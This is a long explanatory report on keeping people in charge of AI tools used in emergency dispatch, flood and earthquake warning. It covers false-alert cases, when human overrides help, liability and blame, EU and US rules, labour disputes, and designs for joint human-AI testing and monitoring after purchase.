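A system can also withhold an alert that would tell the person nothing new. This is attractive for dispatchers, since more than four in five Copenhagen alerts were false, and it suits busy call centres because it takes none of their time. Suppose that 18 of 100 alerts are true and the dispatcher has already recognised 16 of those 18 emergencies. If the system withholds those 16 alerts, only two of the remaining 84 are true, and its positive predictive value falls from 18% to about 2%. Despite this lower figure, the dispatcher has fewer interruptions and has lost no useful information. An agency should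 count how many emergencies the alerts add to those its staff already recognise.

### How much of the task to automate

Automation can take over any of four stages, which Romeo and Conti list as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. An agency doesn't have to choose the same degree of automation for all four. For a wildfire, one reasonable division is:

| Stage | Task | Who does it |
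|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Search satellite images for heat | Software, continuously |
| Analyse it | Predict where the fire will spread | Software, with a fire analyst checking the wind |
| Select an action | Choose which zones to evacuate | Incident commander |
| Carry it out | Send the alert | Software, after the commander approves it |

Domestic Preparedness' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes NOAA's Next Generation Fire System, which detects fires from satellite observations without human help and passes the information to forecasters and land managers. The article also imagines a flood system that automates everything, alerting residents' phones and sending them along evacuation routes before officials have issued a warning. Some people escape earlier, but emergency managers have to check the routes while residents are already driving on them.

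One reason to stop automation at the analysis is that people deciding on an evacuation often know things the software doesn't, such as which nursing home has no drivers that night. LeClerc's experiment gives only weak support for stopping there. It offers a limited comparison between percentages, which automated the analysis, and recommendations, which also automated the choice of action. People did somewhat better with the percentages, but the difference was not statistically significant.

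Automating the search for fires saves time and leaves the decision to the commander, but it can narrow the commander's options. If the software discards a faint heat signal, the commander cannot consider it.

### A false earthquake in Nevada

Earthquake warnings leave no time for human approval like the commander's in the wildfire example. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates, detects an earthquake that has already begun and tries to warn people before the shaking reaches them. When a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck about 63 kilometres east of Carson City, Nevada, in December 2024, the first message went out 16.3 seconds after it began (ShakeAlert, 2024). The strongest waves usually travel at around 3.5 kilometres a second, so they would have taken about 18 seconds to reach the city. A ten-second review by an official would have delayed the warning until after they arrived.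 Even 100 kilometres from the epicentre, the review would have used up most of the 12 seconds available.

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that had not happened. The alert reached phones as far as the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles away, and USGS cancelled it several minutes later (Fang, 2025, *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*). Robert de Groot, who leads the ShakeAlert operations team, told KQED that it was the first entirely false alert of its kind.

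USGS (2026) preliminarily traced the cause to five seismometers. Three gave false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres had malfunctioned, a fourth had broken down, and the fifth was picking up local noise in a city. The software's safeguards against such signals weren't sufficient.

USGS describes faulty data and inadequate safeguards, not a mistake by a learned model. An AI system that had to act within seconds would raise the same problem, because no official could meaningfully review its output in that time. Requiring someone to press "approve" would give the appearance of human control but little actual control.

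Human judgement has to enter through the rules, when people decide how many stations must detect shaking before an alert goes out, how strong the expected shaking must be and which phones to warn. The Nevada case suggests another rule, about which stations count as independent. Suppose each station has a one-in-1,000 chance of sending a false signal at a given moment. Three independent stations would do so together once in a billion moments. But if all three share a communications link that fails one time in 1,000, they could all be wrong that often.

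Requiring data from stations on separate links would probably prevent some false alerts, but waiting for another station takes time. USGS says it is changing how the software recognises and handles false triggers while keeping alerts extremely fast. Under the cost-loss rule, a warning to take cover under a desk can go out on weaker evidence than a signal that shuts down a factory. People can also prepare the cancellation message in advance, since cancellation is the first point at which a person has time to intervene.

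### Does checking cost lives?

If an AI is better than the person checking it, checks can do harm because they delay help and give the person a chance to replace right answers with wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

There is a simple condition for when overruling helps. Suppose a decision has two options, an AI is right with probability a, and people reject a share w of its wrong advice and a share r of its right advice. Their interventions correct (1 − a) × w of all decisions and spoil a × r of them. If all mistakes are equally harmful, overruling helps only when

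w / r > a / (1 − a).

To do better than always following an AI that is right 80% of the time, people must be more than four times as likely to reject its wrong advice as its right advice. That ratio must exceed 19 if the AI is right 95% of the time, and 99 if it is right 99% of the time. In the used-car experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time, so the ratio had to exceed three. Without explanations, people rejected 40.0% of wrong advice and 30.1% of right advice, a ratio of 1.3. They were right about 62% of the time without explanations and about 65% with them, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

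This objection is right about routine checks by people with no additional information. But mistakes in emergencies are rarely equally harmful. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and catching one of its errors prevents 20 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting its advice causes. Human checks then roughly break even if people are about as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. Unequal harms can also be a reason to follow the AI. If it correctly predicts that a levee will fail, an official who overrules it may cause far more harm than one who orders an unnecessary evacuation.

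People can also act while they check an AI's output. A dispatcher can send an ambulance as soon as the AI flags a possible cardiac arrest, ask about the patient's breathing while it is on the way and turn it back if the alert was false. A county can move buses into position while a hydrologist examines a forecast. These early steps use resources that someone else may need, but they are easier to reverse than a full evacuation, and waiting could be fatal.

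If people have had the time, information, skill and authority to correct an AI's decisions and have still made them worse, an agency should stop asking them to approve each one. It can instead use their knowledge to set the system's thresholds, and keep individual review for cases where someone at the scene may have information the model lacks.

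## Who answers for the decision, and what do the rules require?

An official who can overrule an AI may also have to answer for doing so. Officials who act on a flood model's warning can point to the model if no flood comes, but if they overrule it and people drown, the ignored forecast will come up in any inquiry.

Suppose an official disagrees with an AI that has probability q of being right. Following it when it is wrong brings blame F, and overruling it when it is right brings blame O. Overruling is the safer choice for the official's career when

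(1 − q) × F > q × O, which is the same as 1 − q > O/(O + F).

If an official would be blamed equally for following a wrong AI and for overruling a correct one, the official should overrule the AI whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If overruling a correct AI brings four times as much blame as following a wrong one, the official has to be more than 80% sure that the AI is wrong. An official who thinks it is 70% likely to be wrong will therefore follow it anyway, and a laboratory test without blame would not reveal this.

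The best evidence on how people assign such blame comes from medicine. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not help the doctor in the same way. People may judge emergency officials differently, but the result fits officials' preference for advice they can defend.

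Inquiries also cover an unrepresentative set of decisions. A Copenhagen dispatcher who dismissed 100 of the AI's alerts would have been right about the patient roughly 97 times, but investigators would probably examine only the other three.

Blame can also lead officials to ignore AI. In India, district magistrates, who run the administration of their districts, have to decide when to evacuate, how many people to move and where to send them. Sujit Mohanty of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction said in February 2026 that magistrates can't base those decisions on an app without legal backing and enabling policies, according to Business Standard's *AI usage in disaster management needs legal framework*. He said that without this support the apps "will sit there as dashboards".

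In the formula, an unapproved app makes F large. If following a wrong app brings four times as much blame as ignoring a right one, the magistrate will follow the app only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Legal approval solves that problem, but if it protects only officials who follow the app, it could lead them to follow it too readily. A better rule would protect any reasonable decision, including a decision to overrule the app, if the official recorded the evidence available at the time.

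### Who can be sued?

In the United States, people harmed by a government forecast have difficulty winning damages. In 1980, Massachusetts lobstermen drowned in a storm that the National Weather Service had failed to predict. A government weather buoy near the fishing grounds was faulty at the time. A trial judge held the government liable, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in *Brown v. United States* (1986), holding that the law protects the government's discretionary judgements, including those about how to run its forecasting service.

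That protection does not cover a federal employee's failure to follow a specific mandatory instruction, under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Berkovitz v. United States*. A written rule such as "compare the forecast with the gauge before issuing a warning" could make the government easier to sue if someone skips the check. This gives agencies a reason to write vague rules, although staff in a hurry need precise ones. The liability of counties and most 911 centres depends on state law, which varies.

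The developer may also be liable. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software as a product. It lets someone injured by defective software claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. They still have to prove that the defect caused the injury, which could be hard if a dispatcher made the final decision.

### Which tools does the EU AI Act cover?

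The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets its strictest requirements for permitted systems that it classes as *high-risk*. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that can put a system in this class. The entry on emergencies, quoted in EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, includes systems used to "evaluate and classify emergency calls", dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, decide which call gets help first, and triage emergency patients.

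The European Commission's *Essential Services* applies the entry to particular tools. These examples come from draft guidance that was open for consultation until 23 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. They therefore show how the Commission interprets the law but don't settle its meaning.

| Tool | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Sorts calls to 112, the European emergency number, by urgency | High-risk |
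| Listens to a call and helps the call-taker recognise a medical emergency | High-risk |
| Flags life-threatening calls in a queue, while a person decides which to answer first | High-risk |
| Predicts a wildfire's spread and recommends where to send staff | High-risk |
| Predicts a wildfire's spread | Not on the list |
| Identifies flood-prone areas and suggests ways to reduce the damage | Not on the list |
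| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords | Not on the list |

Under this reading, a tool like the one in the Copenhagen trial would be high-risk, while Google's river forecasts would not. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", so a high-risk tool remains high-risk even when a person is in charge of the decision.

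A developer can therefore take a wildfire model off the list by removing its staffing recommendations. That leaves more of the decision to the incident commander, which may be an improvement, but the forecast can still be wrong in the same places. A mistaken flood forecast can endanger far more people than a mistaken ambulance priority. The list is based on how directly a tool influences the dispatch of help, which is only loosely related to how much harm its errors can do.

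Some forecasting systems could still be high-risk because Annex III also covers safety components in critical infrastructure, including road traffic and water supply. The European Commission gives the example of AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. By the same reasoning, a flood model might qualify if it automatically closed a road tunnel, but would not if it only supplied a map.

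### When do the duties begin?

The AI Act is in force, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, but parts of it don't apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duties on staff's AI literacy, which the EU revised in July 2026 |
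| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for new emergency-call and dispatch systems |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

A system counts as older if the first unit of its type and model was sold or used before December 2027. If a call-sorting product first went on sale in 2027, a public dispatch centre could buy it in 2029 and the high-risk duties would not apply until August 2030. The duties may never apply to an older product that is not intended for public authorities. In both cases, a significant change to the design ends the exemption.

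Developers and regulators may disagree about what counts as a significant change. Retraining could make a dispatch model more overconfident, as happened with DeepMind's newer hurricane model, even if the developer considered the design unchanged.

The literacy duty applies to AI systems generally, so it covers an agency that uses a flood forecasting system even if that system isn't on the high-risk list. But the 2026 amendment weakened the duty. Organisations now have to take measures to help their staff develop AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An agency could comply by running a course without checking whether staff can recognise a bad forecast.

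### What must the person overseeing the AI be able to do?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable those people to stay aware of what the Act calls "automation bias".

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes close to the test of meaningful judgement, but Article 26 doesn't mention time. A regulator could treat time as part of the necessary support.

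Awareness of the risk of over-reliance is a weak safeguard against it. In Skitka's flight simulation, telling students that they had to verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce their errors. A developer might argue that a warning in the manual and an hour of training satisfy Article 14, and the article sets no minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch. The duty's practical effect will depend on the standards and on how strictly national authorities enforce them.

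### What applies in the United States?

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. The rules class AI as *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, people's rights, health or safety. AI that performs safety-critical functions in dams or emergency services is presumed to be high-impact.

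Agencies must assess the likely effects of such systems, test them before use, monitor them and train the people who operate them. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, a way for people to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply. After that, they had to stop using systems that didn't meet the requirements unless a waiver or exemption applied.

The American test depends on how a decision is made, while the European list depends on the tool's intended use. A flood forecast could be high-impact under the American test if a federal dam operator relied mainly on it, even though the Commission's draft examples leave flood forecasting off the European list. The American memorandum covers only federal agencies, so on the Skagit, where utilities own the dams, it could apply if the Army Corps of Engineers used AI to direct flood storage behind them, but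 not if the county commissioners used AI to plan an evacuation.

Counties and cities run most emergency management and 911 centres, and their rules come from state law, labour agreements and their own policies. Many emergency management agencies ban generative AI, for example, but these bans are local decisions about staff and don't set a general standard for how accurate an AI-written alert must be.

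### The Syracuse lawsuit

A legal challenge to emergency AI can concern who does the work rather than whether the system is safe. In October 2026, the Civil Service Employees Association sued on behalf of dispatchers in Onondaga County, New York, which includes Syracuse. The union wants to stop the county from using AI to answer certain non-emergency calls (Moss, *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls*, 2026). The union argues that state law prohibits transferring government employees' work to AI software (Police1, *N.Y. dispatcher union sues, alleging AI tool that answers some non-emergency calls*, 2026).

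The tool handles routine calls, about a third of the centre's volume, and transfers suspected emergencies to a person, according to Blaze Media's *Why organized labor hates innovation* (2026). That opinion column accuses the union of putting jobs ahead of better service and reports that the union also considers the rollout a breach of its labour agreement.

Neither legal argument depends on how well the tool works, so a court could stop a tool that never misses an emergency or allow one that often does. Accuracy still matters, even on a line meant for routine calls, because the tool has to recognise an emergency before it can transfer the caller. In the EU, software that separates urgent callers from the rest might well count as classifying emergency calls.

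Onondaga County's *6.17.25 PS Minutes* (2025) describe other AI tools the county was planning. One would summarise and translate calls, and the county expected it to help call-takers without replacing them. Another would check in real time whether call-takers had asked the questions the centre considers important. At the time, staff waited weeks or months for such reviews. Faster feedback could help call-takers correct an omission while the caller is still on the line. The tool could also record every departure from the script, which may discourage call-takers from departing from it when the situation requires it.

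In a similar dispute in Ohio, Hamilton County put its plan for AI to answer non-emergency calls on hold after communications officers sent a cease-and-desist letter objecting to its "unilateral implementation", according to WCPO's *Hamilton County Emergency Communications Center's proposed AI system on hold*. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring employers to inform workers' representatives before introducing a high-risk system in the workplace, but it doesn't give those representatives a veto.

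Dispatchers have a personal interest in keeping the work, but they also know which seemingly routine calls turn out to be urgent. Whatever a court decides, an agency that consults them only after buying the tool has chosen it without that knowledge.

### Do oversight rules ask for something people can't do?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argued that they make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can point to the person in charge instead of fixing the algorithm.

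Much of the experimental evidence, including the nursing and used-car studies, supports the first argument. But participants in those experiments had no outside source of information, so Green's conclusion is less certain for emergencies where someone can check the prediction independently.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could adopt the tool. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which has months to investigate the system, rather than on a duty officer who has minutes. The review would take a small county time and money, and people could die if it delayed a useful flood model. Several counties that use the same product could share the work.

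In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that responsibility after a failure often falls on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the automated system. In her analogy, the operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over when the situation was hardest to understand. Her cases show how an accurate account of the last mistake can leave out the decisions that made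 it likely, but they can't show how often people are blamed unfairly.

A dispatcher who has to rely on machine translation of text messages is in a similar position. If a mistranslation sends help to the wrong place, the call will be logged under the dispatcher's name, even though they had no way to check the translation.

### Why name a decision-maker at all?

The strongest reason to keep a named decision-maker, even if people often can't correct an AI, is legitimacy. An evacuation order closes businesses and sends people from their homes, and residents can vote out a commissioner who issues such orders carelessly. Ginny Katz, who founded a consultancy that helps disaster officials use technology, told Grist that people trust things they perceive as authentic and caring, and that AI-generated content doesn't feel authentic. Some residents may therefore be more willing to follow an order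 that a known official takes responsibility for, though experts interviewed for the article thought it was too early to tell how AI content affects trust in government.

When a named person is responsible for a decision, people also have someone to appeal to. A family whose relative waited too long for an ambulance can ask that person why, and the person has to answer. Article 86 of the AI Act supports this with a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect people. The explanation comes too late to change the dispatch, but it can reveal an error that would harm later callers.

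Agencies also need to know who made a decision so that they can learn from it. If a county knows only that "the system" recommended closing River Road, it can't find out whether anyone saw the gauge, or doubted the forecast and kept quiet. People will answer honestly only if they don't expect punishment for every decision that turned out badly, so a review meant for learning works best when it is separate from discipline.

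None of this requires the named person to be the last one who touched the screen. Responsibility can follow the ability to prevent the error, as in these invented causes of a wrong flood map:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The developer knew the model missed floods on small rivers and didn't disclose it | Developer |
| The agency used one threshold for hospitals, schools and roads | Manager who approved the threshold |
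| The map kept showing a failed gauge's last reading as current | Developer and the agency that accepted the display |
| An official saw a conflicting reading, had time to phone the crew and didn't | Official |

An earthquake alert leaves no time for review, so the people who approved the rules for sending it answer for the decision. This arrangement meets much of Elish's objection, but only if an agency assigns the responsibilities before anything fails, because afterwards everyone in the table has a reason to blame someone else.

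### Why crises make accountability harder

Tina Comes argues in *AI for crisis decisions* (2024) that general principles for ethical AI do not transfer easily to emergencies. Officials normally take longer over decisions with lasting consequences, but in a crisis they have to make them quickly, with poor information and under what she calls cognitive and moral overload. They tend to focus on immediate, local problems and neglect the long-term effects and who bears them.

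Common design advice can fail in an emergency. For example, designers are advised to let people undo what an AI has done, but nobody can undo a decision to send the only helicopter elsewhere while someone drowns. Research on automation also tends to assume one operator and one machine. In a disaster, many agencies, volunteers and residents act at once and their roles change as the event develops, so it is harder to tell whose decision caused the harm.

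Comes points out that principles for AI can conflict. Guidelines often call for AI that is transparent, explainable, fair and accountable, but an agency can't always have all four. In an emergency, an explanation may take time that a patient doesn't have. Crisis responders also work under principles such as humanity and solidarity, which nobody has translated into instructions that software can follow.

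Suppose a boat crew can rescue 12 people an hour from a flooded street or three an hour from scattered farms. Software that maximises rescues per hour will send every boat to the street first, and the farms will wait until the street is clear. An official might reserve one boat for the farms because their residents have an equal claim to help. Comes cites a finding that time pressure makes people favour equal outcomes over efficient ones, so the official's plan may differ most from the software's when there is least time to discuss it.

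Automation can also hide such choices. One argument for automatic triggers, such as those that release disaster aid, is that they take decisions away from politicians with an interest in the result. Comes replies that this shifts power to the people who choose the data and thresholds, and may replace an opaque political decision with an opaque technical one. A published threshold is easier to inspect than a politician's motives, so her objection applies mainly to triggers that the public can't examine.

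Her argument is conceptual, and she calls for research, including simulation games, on how people and AI behave in crises. She proposes deciding in advance which principles should take priority. That is sensible for a flood season, when commissioners have months to debate how many boats to reserve, but she notes that objectives shift during a crisis. If the road to the farms washes out overnight, someone must have the authority to change the software's priorities, and residents should be able to find out afterwards who changed them and why.

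## How can an agency test its people and its AI together?

An emergency manager buying an AI product can easily find out what it is supposed to do, but not how well people make decisions with it. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, published the most complete survey of the US market. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,179 products from 717 companies.

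### What a buyer can learn today

About 53% of the products support response, 36% recovery and 12% preparedness, although emergency managers spend most of their time on preparedness. More products support situational awareness than any other task, but most supply only one kind of information, such as weather or satellite images, so staff still have to combine it with other information. Few products help organisations coordinate with one another.

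| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Products that need a continuous connection | 78% |
| Products that work fully offline | 10% |
| Products that need technical work to connect them to existing systems | 62% |
| Products that depend on another product | 19% |
| Companies that don't advertise round-the-clock technical help | 68% |
| Products whose company claims to follow one of two main AI governance standards | Under 1% |

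A flood can cut the connection that a flood map depends on. Jensen and colleagues suggest asking what happens if the connection drops for ten minutes during an incident, or for a day. The company's servers may also go down while the county's own network is still working.

Independent auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, one of the two governance standards, but nobody can independently verify a company's claim to follow the other, the US government's voluntary framework. A certificate would cover how the company manages its AI but not how often its flood forecasts are right.

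Jensen and colleagues worked almost entirely from public information, which they collected partly with language models and then checked. They did not observe how the products perform, and they left open whether language models can support emergency management tasks effectively. Nearly three-quarters of the products had documented use at several sites or in several countries, but this shows only that customers have installed them. A buyer can phone those customers and ask about a time when the product was wrong and what the staff did next.

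Jensen and colleagues propose an independent clearinghouse that would evaluate products and publish buyers' guides. It would be modelled on SAVER, a Department of Homeland Security programme that assesses emergency responders' equipment. A clearinghouse could save hundreds of counties from repeating the same software tests, but it couldn't tell a county how its own staff would use the software.

### Joint Activity Testing

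The researchers behind the nursing study explain how Joint Activity Testing works in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). An agency could apply it in four steps:

1. Collect cases from its own work, ranging from routine to very hard.
2. Check how well the AI does on each case, and make sure the set includes good, mediocre and bad outputs.
3. Ask the people who would use the system to decide cases with it and without it.
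4. Plot their performance against the difficulty of the cases instead of reporting one average.

In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe measuring the joint performance of people and machine as the challenge increases. The quality of the AI's output can serve as one measure of challenge, because a badly wrong forecast makes a case harder for the person who sees it. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

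| AI output | Sound decisions without the AI | Sound decisions with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 75% | 95% |
| Mediocre | 70% | 75% |
| Bad | 80% | 35% |

If the AI's output is good 90% of the time, mediocre 8% and bad 2%, the share of sound decisions rises from about 75% to 92%. But when the output is bad, staff make fewer than half as many sound decisions as they would without it. Those cases can be easy for people. In the nursing study, the algorithm performed poorly on some patients whom nurses assessed easily without it.

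The method's most ambitious aim is to predict how a team will cope with untested cases. If performance falls gradually as cases get harder, the team may manage a slightly worse case, whereas a sudden collapse suggests that it won't. Such predictions are reasonable for a flood slightly larger than those tested, but much weaker for one unlike any of them. An outside review, *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), calls the group's work promising but "not yet definitive". Most of the group's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants, according to Ohio State University, which promotes the method for commercial use.

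The case for testing people with bad outputs doesn't depend on those predictions. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also calls for testing teams in abnormal situations that may exceed the AI's limits. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the things to test during development, when changes cost less.

Testing people and AI together is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on past data, and it requires expertise. An agency can't avoid these tests by relying on its experienced staff because, according to AI Frontiers, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes.

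A cheaper first step is to inspect the display. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers 14 design principles meant to help people and machines detect events, make sense of them and coordinate. By checking a display against such principles, an agency could reject an obviously poor product in an afternoon. But Rayo says a technology that does well on them probably still needs to be tested with people using it before it is ready.

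### A one-day exercise for an operations centre

In this invented example, which an agency would have to adapt and try out, two teams work in separate rooms. Each has a duty officer, representatives of the police, public works and the hospital, and an official who can order an evacuation. Organisers replay a past flood in stages and ask for 24 decisions, about 15 minutes apart.

Both teams make all 24 decisions, and each sees the AI map and its written summary for half of them. The teams take turns, so for each decision one team has the AI and the other does not. The team without the AI still has the official forecast, the gauges and residents' calls, because the test is meant to show whether the AI improves on what the county already has.

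Twelve of the AI outputs are good, four are mediocre and eight are bad. The table shows five bad outputs and, in the last row, a good one that staff may be tempted to reject.

| AI output | Who sees it | What reveals the truth | Sound response |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Road is flooded, though it is dry | Everyone | Public works has a crew there | Phone the crew and keep the road open |
| A street is dry, though a creek is flooding it | Everyone | Police receive two calls from residents | Warn the street and send someone to look |
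| The river is steady, because the gauge failed five hours ago | Everyone | The time of the last reading | Treat the river level as unknown |
| The summary omits a closed road on the way to the shelter | Duty officer | The police log | Change the route |
| The hospital has a 2% chance of flooding | Hospital representative | The latest official forecast gives 15% | Question the map and prepare to move patients |
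| Water will go over a levee that has always held | Everyone | A gauge upstream is at a record high | Act on the warning |

In several rows, only one person has the evidence that reveals the truth, so the exercise tests whether that person speaks up and the others listen. Organisers should also cut the product's connection once for ten minutes and once for an hour.

Where possible, the bad outputs should be real mistakes made by the product, because mistakes that organisers invent may be easier to spot. The county can ask the company to run the product on past local floods and choose from the errors.

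Participants should know that some outputs will be wrong, but not which ones or how many. This warning and the unusually high number of errors will probably make them more careful than on a normal shift, so a bad result is more informative than a good one.

Observers should record:

- when each output appeared and who looked at it
- who checked it, how, and how long that took
- who first doubted it, and whether they told anyone
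- what the team decided, and when

If nobody doubted a wrong output, the county may need a different display. If the public works officer knew that River Road was dry but kept quiet, the county should change how it runs its meetings. Before the exercise, local experts should agree on which responses would be sound given the available evidence, so that nobody judges a decision by how the old flood turned out.

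The county should also decide in advance which results would stop the purchase:

| Result | What the county does |
|---|---|
| The product presents old data as current, or gives no notice that it has lost its connection | Doesn't buy it until the company fixes this, even if the teams coped |
| A team using the AI misses a danger to life that the other team caught without it | Pauses the purchase, finds the cause and repeats the test with new cases and people |
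| Teams make at least three fewer sound decisions on the eight bad outputs with the AI than without it | Does the same |
| Good outputs neither improve decisions nor save time | Doesn't buy it |

One missed danger could be chance, so it leads to a repeat test rather than rejection. The county should set a date for that test, because people can also die when a useful product is delayed. Setting the rules beforehand helps officials resist a sales demonstration. AI Frontiers reports that every product the group tested had looked impressive on its own, which put organisations under considerable pressure to deploy it.

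Ten participants is a realistic number. NOAA (2022) planned to select 20 emergency managers for tabletop exercises on probability forecasts and work with five at a time for two days each. A county with only one emergency manager could join with several neighbouring counties to fill two teams.

### What does a test without failures prove?

If people fail to catch an AI error with probability p, the chance that they catch all of n independent errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

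(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

A team that catches all 60 errors in a test could still have a true failure rate of about 5%, according to an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*.

| Errors tested, all caught | Failure rate the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row shows the exercise above, calculated exactly because the approximation is poor for small numbers. Even if the teams catch every bad output in the exercise, they might miss almost a third of such errors in the long run. One miss in 60 would raise the upper limit from 5% to about 8%.

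These limits are also optimistic, because 60 decisions by one team aren't 60 independent tests. If the duty officer never looks at the time of a gauge reading, the team will make the same mistake each time. The calculation also applies only to errors like those in the test, so catching 300 false floods wouldn't show that the team would notice a real one the AI had missed.

Counties can learn more from small tests by pooling their results. Ten counties that each ran the exercise with eight bad outputs would have 80 trials, and a perfect result would lower the limit to just under 4%. They would need to use the same product and display, and to publish their failures as well as their successes.

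An agency can also test the software separately on thousands of past cases, which is much cheaper than assembling teams. If those tests show that the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and people might miss up to 31% of its errors, then up to about 0.6% of decisions could go wrong because of an uncaught error. That estimate is useful for routine road closures but much less useful for a record flood, when the AI may be wrong far more often and its errors may be harder to notice.

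### Watching the system after purchase

A product that passed the exercise may behave differently on the county's own rivers. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI advice in hospitals, recommends documenting how the system performs in the local population, as staff encounter it, instead of relying on the developer's validation paper. A county could begin by running the flood model for a season without showing its forecasts to decision-makers. It would then have a record of the model's hits and misses and of decisions the model hadn't influenced.

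Once staff use the system, each log entry should link the advice to the decision and the outcome. For River Road, the entry would include the 30% forecast, the model version, the time of the data, who opened the forecast, what they decided and why, and whether water reached the road. Software can fill in most of this. The duty officer should only have to choose a reason from a short list, because there is little time to write during a flood.

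*The AI Colleague*, a paper on teamwork in medicine, suggests studying the quality of staff's decisions to override the AI. Many managers will instead look first at the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that staff reject. If it falls from 20% to 5% in a year, the AI may have improved, but staff may also have stopped checking its advice or stopped opening it in difficult cases. A target for overrides would make matters worse, because people could meet it by rejecting good advice.

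To measure that quality, the agency has to review the advice staff accepted as well as the advice they rejected. Suppose staff accept 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. A manager who investigates only overrides will miss all 50. A random sample of 60 accepted recommendations has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones.

If a dispatcher rejects the AI's choice and sends the ambulance to another patient, nobody can observe what would have happened had the dispatcher followed it. For low-risk decisions, an agency can withhold the advice in randomly chosen cases and compare results, as the Swedish ambulance trial did, but it shouldn't withhold a credible warning that a levee is about to fail.

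Near misses deserve the same attention as harmful errors. If the map shows a false flood on River Road and an officer learns by phoning the crew that the road is dry, no harm follows, so the error may never appear in an incident report. *NAIL-G*, a framework for the use of AI in nursing, suggests tracking the number of AI-related incidents and near misses each quarter, the time taken to address them, and the share of recommendations that staff independently verify. The time taken to address problems is easier to interpret than the number of reports, which could rise because the AI is getting worse or because staff have become more willing to report.

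The agency can use these near misses as cases in the next exercise. It should also repeat a shorter test after every major update, with some cases that the company hasn't seen. AI Frontiers warns that patches can introduce new weaknesses and that no test will find all of them, so staff still need to practise recovering from unexpected failures.

### Practising without the AI, and with a faulty one

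Staff who rarely work without AI may become less able to do so. The most direct evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards.

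That is a large fall over a few months, but the researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, and the patients or the workload may have changed too. Nobody has shown a similar decline among dispatchers or emergency managers. The review *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* argues that evaluations should include recovery from failures and whether people keep their skills. By that standard, a tool that helps people find more problems may still fail if it makes them less vigilant when they work without it.

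Emergency agencies have a reason to practise without AI even if skills don't decline. Most products stop working when the connection fails, so staff may lose the flood map during a severe flood. The half of the exercise without AI lets them practise for this. If the county repeats the exercise every year with cases of similar difficulty, it can also see whether unaided decisions are getting worse, though staff turnover will make the trend harder to interpret.

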